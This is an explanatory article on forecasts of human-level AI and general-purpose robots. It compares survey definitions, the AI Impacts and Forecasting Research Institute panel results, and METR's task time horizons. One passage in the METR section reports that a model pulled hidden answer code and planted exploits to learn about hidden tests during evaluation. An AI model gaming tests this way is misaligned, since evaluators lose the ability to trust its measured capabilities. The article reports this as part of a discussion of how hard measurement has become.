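# When human-level AI and humanoid robots are expected, and how long specialised systems will do most of the work

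## What is being forecast: human-level AI, general-purpose robots and specialised systems

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence estimate when machines will be able to do most or all of the work that people now do. They come from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels run by forecasting organisations, and individual writers. Related forecasts estimate when robots, usually with a roughly human shape, will be able to do many kinds of physical work. The dates range from the late 2020s to the next century, and many forecasters expect machines built for a single job to do most of the work until then.

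The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about how fast the technology will advance, but much of the difference comes from people using the same name for different events.

### Narrow and general machines

A narrow (or specialised) system is software or a machine that does one task or a small family of tasks, such as a robot vacuum or a program that only flags suspicious card payments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most kinds of work. Forecasters have never agreed on how skilled those humans must be or how many kinds of work the AI must do, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

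In *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*, the roboticist Matthew Mason (2026) imagines a universe of tasks, where a task is anything a person might ask a robot to do. Each robot's scope is a blob in that universe. A welding robot has a small blob, as does a robot that fills orders in a warehouse, while a generalist equal to a human would have a big one. Among animals, the octopus and human blobs overlap, but neither contains the other because each animal has abilities that the other lacks. The ant blob does not overlap the human one at all, unless one ignores scale.

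Today's general software, such as ChatGPT, can do a wide range of human work in writing, translation and programming, and it reads faster than any person, but it cannot wash a dish. A system can be very broad and still be unable to do a whole category of human work. For most AI forecasts, that category is physical work.

Mason's picture uses a blob to show which tasks a machine can do, but not how quickly or reliably it does them, or at what cost. A robot with a huge blob that drops one plate in twenty may still be a worse choice for washing dishes than a dishwasher. Mason drew the picture for a debate at IROS, a large robotics conference, where he argued for specialist robots. The moderators, Ken Goldberg and Andrea Bajcsy, described generalist robots only by their range, as able to do everything humans can do, but described specialists as doing specific tasks "reliably and rapidly".

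### General-purpose robots and humanoids

A general-purpose robot is one that people can use for many different physical tasks without re-engineering it for each. An ordinary factory arm counts as narrow because, although it can hold either a welding torch or a gripper, someone has to design the fixtures, write the program and test the result for each task.

The word "humanoid" refers to a robot's body. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation in 2025, a professor of interactive media at Swinburne University describes humanoids as machines with arms, legs, a torso and a head, which typically walk upright on two legs. Engineers choose that shape because homes and workplaces already suit human bodies. A walking machine can in principle climb stairs, for example, which a wheeled vacuum cannot. The hope is that one humanoid could therefore do many jobs. The International Federation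 of Robotics (IFR), which represents national robot associations, describes the vision as a general-purpose robot that performs "not just one task, but many".

But a humanoid robot can still be specialised. A two-legged machine that only carries boxes from a shelf to a conveyor has as narrow a scope as a vacuum cleaner. The federation acknowledges, in text reprinted in Foundry Trade Journal's *Humanoid Robots*, that humanoids do not yet serve as general-purpose tools and that "dedicated purpose" humanoids are much closer to deployment.

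A general-purpose robot does not need a human shape, and could well have wheels and two fingers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider a future in which either humanoids or mobile manipulators (one or two robot arms on a moving base) can do most manual tasks. They also point out that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with only simple grippers.

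Autonomy is a separate matter. The Swinburne professor gives the example of humanoid kick-boxers, which keep their own balance through complex kicks and punches while people choose their moves. A video of a humanoid at work therefore doesn't show how many other jobs the robot could do, or how much of this job a person is doing for it.

### Three definitions behind the dates

Most widely quoted dates for human-level AI rest on one of three definitions. Two come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. Some respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives once machines working without help can do every task to a higher standard than human workers and at a lower cost. Others were asked about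 full automation of labour, which is achieved when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

The other definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report on a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. The standard is human performance in 2025, and the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote gives a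 different threshold, beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Forecasting Research Institute's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
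| Physical work | Yes, by the wording | Yes | No |
| Human standard | Human workers | Human workers | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | Below human cost | Below human cost | Up to five times human cost |
| One system for everything? | Not necessary | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Stage | Technically possible | Technically possible | On sale |

Both AI Impacts definitions should cover physical work, since laying bricks is a task and bricklaying is an occupation. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation made up of tasks, so HLMI should bring full or nearly full automation of labour. But in the latest AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024, respondents put the even-odds year at 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

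Grace and colleagues found an even wider gap in 2023 and say they do not know why. They suggest that respondents may have pictured physical manipulation when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or that some may have taken full automation to require adoption, although the question ruled this out. The order of questions may matter too. Before the full-automation question, respondents had to estimate dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, which could have made them more cautious. If the explanation about physical manipulation is right, many HLMI dates are forecasts about software, regardless of the definition. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to the two questions, which makes most sense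 if both are forecasts of the same event.

Neither AI Impacts definition requires a general machine. Full automation of labour would hold if engineers could build a separate machine for each occupation, such as one for bricklaying and another for surgery. In Mason's terms, thousands of small blobs could together cover the whole human region. Only the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a single system to cover the occupations. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect every job to become automatable and specialised machines to do the automating.

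The abbreviation HLMI does not always mean the same thing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines collectively being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a lower bar than "every task". Under looser definitions, the date is even earlier or has already passed. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, describing AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. A poll this small is weak evidence about the state of AI, but the definition allows that answer because it sets no condition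 on cost or on the share of occupations covered.

### Technically possible, on sale, deployed at scale

Any capability has at least three arrival dates. It is technically possible once a leading developer could build it, on sale once customers can buy it, and deployed at scale once many customers pay for it and use it routinely, not just in demonstrations or trials.

The AI Impacts surveys concern technical possibility. Both of their questions about human-level performance include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". For individual tasks, such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues define feasible as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale. None of the three definitions requires AI to have actually taken over anyone's job.

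In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander separates the date when AI could do most knowledge work from the date when it actually does. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and calls the time between reaching AGI and AI doing even half of those jobs the "diffusion gap". During that gap, companies have to release the system, get past regulation and fit it to particular workplaces, and he gives only a 50% chance that this will take less than ten years. He also gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. Someone who shares both estimates could still expect people to be doing most office work in 2040.

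Robots face a further delay because someone has to manufacture each one, whereas software can spread almost instantly by copying. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, so production would lag even if robots suddenly became far more capable.

The dates need not come in the order given above, at least for a product that people buy for what it may do later. Humanoid bodies went on sale before a general-purpose robot worker was technically possible. Anyone with several thousand dollars can already buy a humanoid, but most of today's models cannot do much useful work, according to Denain and Rivière, and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

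### Median and conditional forecasts

A group's median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. One person's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median answer among its experts, while Alexander's 2034 is his own median.

A conditional forecast assumes that something else comes true. The institute's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at 80%.

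If AGI arrives this century, the experts put a 50% chance on it arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance on it arriving by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8, the probability that AGI arrives this century at all, gives unconditional chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation puts the unconditional 50% date at about 2057. This estimate is rough because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly, but it shows that 2050 is several years too early to be quoted as the experts' even-odds date.

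The event being forecast is also slightly odd. Panellists predict when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could happen before or after AGI actually arrives. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a different question put to the same panel. For that question, respondents estimated what share of panellists would later choose the label "rapid" for AI progress, but the report's text presented the result as the probability of rapid progress.

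HLMI dates are also conditional, because respondents had to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. People seldom quote this condition, and the full-automation question did not include it. The headline year in these surveys is what AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls an "aggregate forecast", not a median of the respondents' own years. The researchers fit a probability curve to each person's three answers, average all the curves, and read off the year in which the average passes 50%.

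### What it would mean for specialised systems to dominate

A claim that specialised systems will dominate for some decades could refer to units, revenue, users or hours of work, and whether they rank ahead of general-purpose systems can depend on which of these is measured.

Manufacturers make far more specialised robots than humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that 2025 production included about 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuums, along with 16 million drones, 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16,000 humanoids, or roughly 2,000 wheeled robots for every humanoid. Robotic arms would make up a much larger share of operating hours than of machines, because a factory may keep an arm busy through every shift, whereas a robot vacuum runs for a while and then sits on its dock. Unit sales can also grow much faster than revenue. Chinese manufacturers have cut the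 price of four-legged robots to less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges, so sales can multiply while the market's total value barely changes.

Mason's example of a sensible mixture is a kitchen, where the cook is the generalist and the dishwasher, rice cooker and blender are the specialists. The specialists easily outnumber the cook. Whether they also work more hours varies from evening to evening, but the cook does more kinds of task.

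Counting units is not very informative for software, because an extra copy costs almost nothing. Counting users favours general-purpose chatbots, which one person may use for a recipe and another for a contract. Counting completed operations could favour a narrow program such as the card-payment filter, which may check millions of transactions a day for people who never know they are using it.

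## What surveys of experts and forecasters say about human-level AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI four times since 2016, using almost the same questions each time. For each round, the table shows the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of human-level AI.

| Researchers answered in | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
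|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The table's dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth are as Portfolio reports them. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. The paper came out in September 2026, more than 18 months after the researchers answered, so 2042 is what they expected at the end of 2024.

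Between 2016 and 2024, the even-odds date for HLMI went from 45 years away to 18. The date barely moved in the first six years, then jumped 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The jump doesn't seem to be explained by Grace's team inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two, the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, gave much the same answers as the full sample.

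Forecasts for narrower achievements moved far less. Researchers in both rounds estimated when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks. On average, the dates moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers based their forecasts for human-level AI on when machines will do particular tasks, the two sets of dates should move roughly together. It seems more likely that the events of that year changed their general sense of how far off human-level AI was.

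### The gap between tasks and occupations

In every round of the survey, researchers have predicted that full automation of labour will come more than half a century after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two should arrive at about the same time. Respondents are randomly assigned to one question or the other, and both groups are large, so the gap must come from how the questions differ.

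The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation also appears in the raw answers, so it isn't a product of the statistics. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, lists these answers. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 30% for HLMI within 20 years and 2% for full automation in the same period.

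Neither the order of the questions nor a tendency to picture physical work only when asked about occupations would show which date is closer to what researchers would believe if they considered both questions together. Another 2023 result gives some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating at the same rate gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. However, the question covers only areas that AI researchers work in. Someone who studies machine translation can expect it to reach human level in 19 years without having any view on when machines could do a plumber's job.

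A subtler change of wording also changes the dates. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the second group's implied the same chance by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Asking for a probability produced later dates in each of the first three rounds. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence against relying on any single answer.

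Readers mostly hear about HLMI, the earlier event. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for human-level performance. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation.

### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent supplies three points. Based on the median answers, a typical person who named years for HLMI might have said 10% within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To estimate the chance for any other year, the researchers have to draw a curve through or near those points.

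The curves fitted to respondents' answers were gamma distributions, which have a long tail to the right. Each has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. A minority of the fits were poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast changed very little.

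The method of combining people matters much more. Averaging the years is hopeless because a few people give enormous numbers: the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues instead average the probabilities. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the chances that each of N respondents gives for the event happening by year t, the combined chance is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

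Adamczewski takes the median of those chances instead. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by some year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 90% and 100%. The mean is 39% and the median is 5%, and neither describes well what the five people think.

In the answers about full automation by 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. A combined forecast of 50% in such a case mostly reflects how many people are in each cluster, not a shared belief that the odds are even.

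He also pools the HLMI and full-automation answers, giving them equal weight. The table compares his result with the results of the original method.

| 2023 data | 20% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years later than the date most people quote from the same survey. Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose the median partly for convenience, since the median of the years gives the same answer as the median of the probabilities. But if the HLMI group was thinking about software and the other group about builders and nurses, the 2073 date combines forecasts of different things.

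He advises anyone summarising the survey to give a range, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and to show how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%. The narrow bands around the curves in the published charts can hide this disagreement, because they show how precisely the researchers measured the average opinion. The bands would get narrower with more respondents, even if people still disagreed widely.

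### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel whose members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, their median arrival date was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2039 is therefore 20% (0.8 × 25%). Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, but their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

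Multiplying the median answers can give a result far from the true median. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI this century at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it arrives, at 50%, 20% and 70% respectively. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and about 67%, so the true median is 25%. With other numbers, the product could be too low instead. The estimate that the experts' unconditional chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057 is therefore too rough to distinguish 2055 from 2060.

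The same panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is a level 8 technology, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore saw about a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only roughly a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Part of the difference may arise because the first figure is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the second is a median. Some panellists may also expect enormous effects from AI that still falls short in one or two professions, which would fail the institute's definition.

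The panel's dates are hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts results. The institute's AGI doesn't have to do physical work or succeed at every task, so it should arrive before HLMI. Yet the LEAP experts' even-odds date is about 15 years later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI, even though the panel answered 16 months later and had seen more progress. Some of the gap could come from the stricter parts of the institute's definition, such as the 90th-percentile standard and the requirement that the system be on sale. Some could also come from the panel's makeup, since it includes many people who don't publish machine-learning papers. The choice of respondents and the form of the question seem to affect the date at least as much as the abilities the machine must have.

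The institute has since corrected the panel's first report, according to an update posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The report had presented the share of panellists forecast to choose the "rapid" scenario as the probability of rapid AI progress. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose that scenario as the closest match to the state of AI by 2030.

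A forecast share can be very different from a probability. If all 100 members of a panel believe there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, their expected share is 23%, and so is the chance they give to a majority choosing it. If they are instead certain that exactly 23 people will choose it, the expected share is still 23%, but they see no chance of a majority. The AGI question doesn't have this problem, because panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

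### Metaculus and other forecasts

Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, expect AGI earlier than either group. Grace and colleagues cite a median forecast that moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so a median from the site is of little use without the date it was recorded. They also choose which questions to answer, whereas Grace's team tries to contact every author at a fixed set of venues.

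In 2023, the median was 2039 on Metaculus and 2047 among AI researchers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had a median of 2043. These dates are fairly close, even though the forecasters used different definitions. Dates from formal models vary far more. Grace and colleagues list median dates of 2052 for a model that estimates the necessary computing power by comparison with biological brains, after 2100 for two others, and after 3000 for one based on the rate of new insights. People's forecasts may agree partly because the forecasters read one another's work, which would make the agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The dates also don't all refer to the same event, since some forecasts are for AI that transforms the economy, which it could do without being general.

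The October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers used a looser definition and produced much earlier dates. Playtech reports that, besides the 22.3% who thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, which makes about two-thirds in total. But 52.4% also said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must think both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is here or will be within five years. They may expect a breakthrough very soon, may think it has already happened, or may have answered two quick questions without comparing them.

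### Who answers

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts found email addresses for 92% of the authors who had published at the six venues in the previous year. In a pilot, it offered payment to one group of 1,003 people and nothing to another group of the same size, and then decided to pay everyone $50. Of those it reached, 15% responded, compared with 17% in 2022 and, as Portfolio reports, 10% in the 2024 round.

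A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply expect different things from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 round and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects to the questions about extinction, but refusals like his could also affect the dates if researchers who dislike those questions tend to think that human-level AI is far away.

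Katja Grace argues in *FAQ*, a post about the surveys' methodology, that such people are too few to matter much. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who started reached the end. When she asked people who declined the 2024 round why, two of the 12 who replied mentioned the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies are far too few to settle the question. The completion figures are better evidence, although they don't cover people who recognised the survey and deleted the email.

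Grace did measure one bias in the opposite direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expect HLMI sooner than others do, so correcting for this would make the combined date earlier.

A more basic problem is that the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the six venues from which the team invites participants. The team acknowledges this, according to Portfolio. Including more of these researchers would add both knowledge and bias, since they have seen systems that nobody outside has used but also have money and reputations tied up in rapid progress. Similarly, the heads of the leading laboratories expect much faster progress than the median expert on the LEAP panel.

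In 2023, only 7.6% of the researchers who answered said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than humans. Enthusiasts and campaigners are therefore unlikely to be driving the results, but the headline dates are mostly quick guesses by people whose expertise is in something else. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, and that experts in many subjects have forecast poorly.

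### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, so forecasters can only be tested on questions that resolve sooner, such as the LEAP panel's question about software tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long they take a skilled human. When the panel's survey opened in April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long those tasks would be, at the same success rate, by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters.

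On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the growth experts had expected by December had already happened.

The new result made the experts' near-term forecast look too cautious, and their longer-term forecast looks more cautious still. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace models would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert gave 2030 as the year by which models would have a 50% chance of reaching eight hours, while superforecasters gave 2028. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown after 2026, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent.

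Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 estimated when AI would be able to do 18 tasks that a 2016 survey had also covered, and for 15 of them they gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had. This doesn't necessarily mean the 2016 group was too optimistic, because the survey keeps tasks on its list even if AI can already do them, and respondents can only say how many years away a task is. A task that became feasible in 2019 can't get a date before the year of the survey, so it may look delayed even though AI can already do it.

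The 2023 respondents seem to have been too pessimistic about mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. Within a year of their answers, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition problems are much easier than research, but the result was an early sign that AI would progress faster in mathematics than the respondents expected.

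Someone who defends the long-range dates can accept all of this. METR's tasks are software tasks with a clear test of success, and AI will probably improve fastest on tasks of that kind. The date of AGI as the institute defines it depends on the non-physical occupation that AI takes longest to learn. A panellist could be badly wrong about programming in 2026 and still be right that AI won't be able to do some profession's work until the 2050s, perhaps because the results of that work take years to judge or because most of what a worker needs to know was never written down.

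This is a fair reply, but it only shows that the long-range forecasts could be right. It gives no reason to think that people who underestimated progress where measurements are plentiful can judge it better where there are hardly any. The direction of past revisions also matters, because forecasters who made full use of what they knew would revise their dates later about as often as earlier. The HLMI date has moved earlier in all three revisions since 2016, and LEAP members who rated AI's expected impact in both 2025 and 2026 raised their ratings on average. Three revisions are not many, though, one of them was by a single year, and the date for full automation moved 28 years later before it began to move earlier. The record is a reason to lean somewhat earlier than the surveys' dates for AI that does non-physical work, but it is too short to show by how many years.

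## The case for human-level AI within ten years

People who expect human-level AI by the mid-2030s argue mainly from what AI systems can already do. Surveys offer them little support, because researchers and expert panels mostly give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving only by the 2040s or 2050s. But the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. They expect this growth to continue or speed up, because AI now does part of the research that produces better AI, and AI companies have fast-rising revenue to spend on computing power. They argue that a few more years of this growth would produce AI that can finish projects that take a skilled person months, and that such AI could soon do most non-physical work.

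### How METR measures a time horizon

The figures on task length come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley with about 30 staff. Philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing each task as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

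An AI model equipped with tools then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the task's length, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^b]

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which p reaches 0.8, which works out at h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

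A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

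In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and published new values, some of which appear below. It corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values differ somewhat from those published in January.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
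| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. For models from 2023 onwards, it doubled every 131 days, and for those from 2024 onwards, every 89 days. The choice of tasks accounts for some of this apparent speed-up. With the old task set, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days, so switching to the new set shortened METR's estimate by about a fifth.

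Measurement has become harder since then. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the best models now complete nearly all the tasks in its set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of five to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

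Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task, and in others it included exploits in its submissions to find out about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same basic setup, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the relevant abilities of public models as both improving fast and getting harder to measure. The evidence for rapid growth up to early 2026 is good, but it is much less certain whether growth has sped up since.

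### Extending the line

Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR extended the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They calculated that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carried over to real work.

The same calculation can start from the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published for Mythos Preview in May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 5.75 times to reach it. That takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 40 months if it doubles every seven. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 9.3 doublings.

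| Time to double | 80% horizon reaches a working month | 80% horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 |

An error in the starting point makes little difference. If the true horizon in May was half of METR's figure, every date would be later by one doubling time, which is seven months at most. The growth rate matters far more, and it has to hold well beyond the range METR can currently measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects the same trend to horizons of a working month and a working year. It leaves out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours and describes its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

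METR found that an exponential fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. METR has seen no slowdown since. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so a good fit so far can't show when growth will slow.

The calculation also assumes that a month-long task differs from a day-long one only in length. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems remain one-hour tasks. Still, length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship bends noticeably for tasks of between two and 30 minutes. It could bend again between a day and a month, where METR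 has almost no data.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) helps show how much this matters. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If it has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, that chance halves with every additional 16 hours of work. The same agent would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about five hours, but a 99% chance only if the task took 14 minutes.

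Defenders of the trend can answer that the 80% horizon has grown at much the same rate as the 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, although it doesn't measure the 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks. If all the horizons double at the same rate, requiring greater reliability delays the date but doesn't stop progress.

### From software tasks to other work

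METR doesn't claim that an eight-hour horizon would let AI do everyone's job. The people it times are new to each task and usually take longer than someone who knows the project. Its software tasks also have clear instructions, and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that someone has to judge.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these differences make the graph almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He lists several that METR's researchers had acknowledged: agents never have to coordinate or compete, they seldom have to save a scarce resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes. AI may also be improving fastest on tasks like METR's because they can be scored automatically, which, as Ord points out, suits reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good scores.

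METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to benchmarks in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

This result helps the case for short timelines more than Witkin allows. If AI's horizon on one kind of work is 100 times shorter than on another, it is only about 6.6 doublings behind, or a little under four years at one doubling every seven months. But the additional evidence also comes from benchmarks, and METR found that agents performed worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when researchers judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. AI's horizon on messy work could therefore start lower and grow more slowly.

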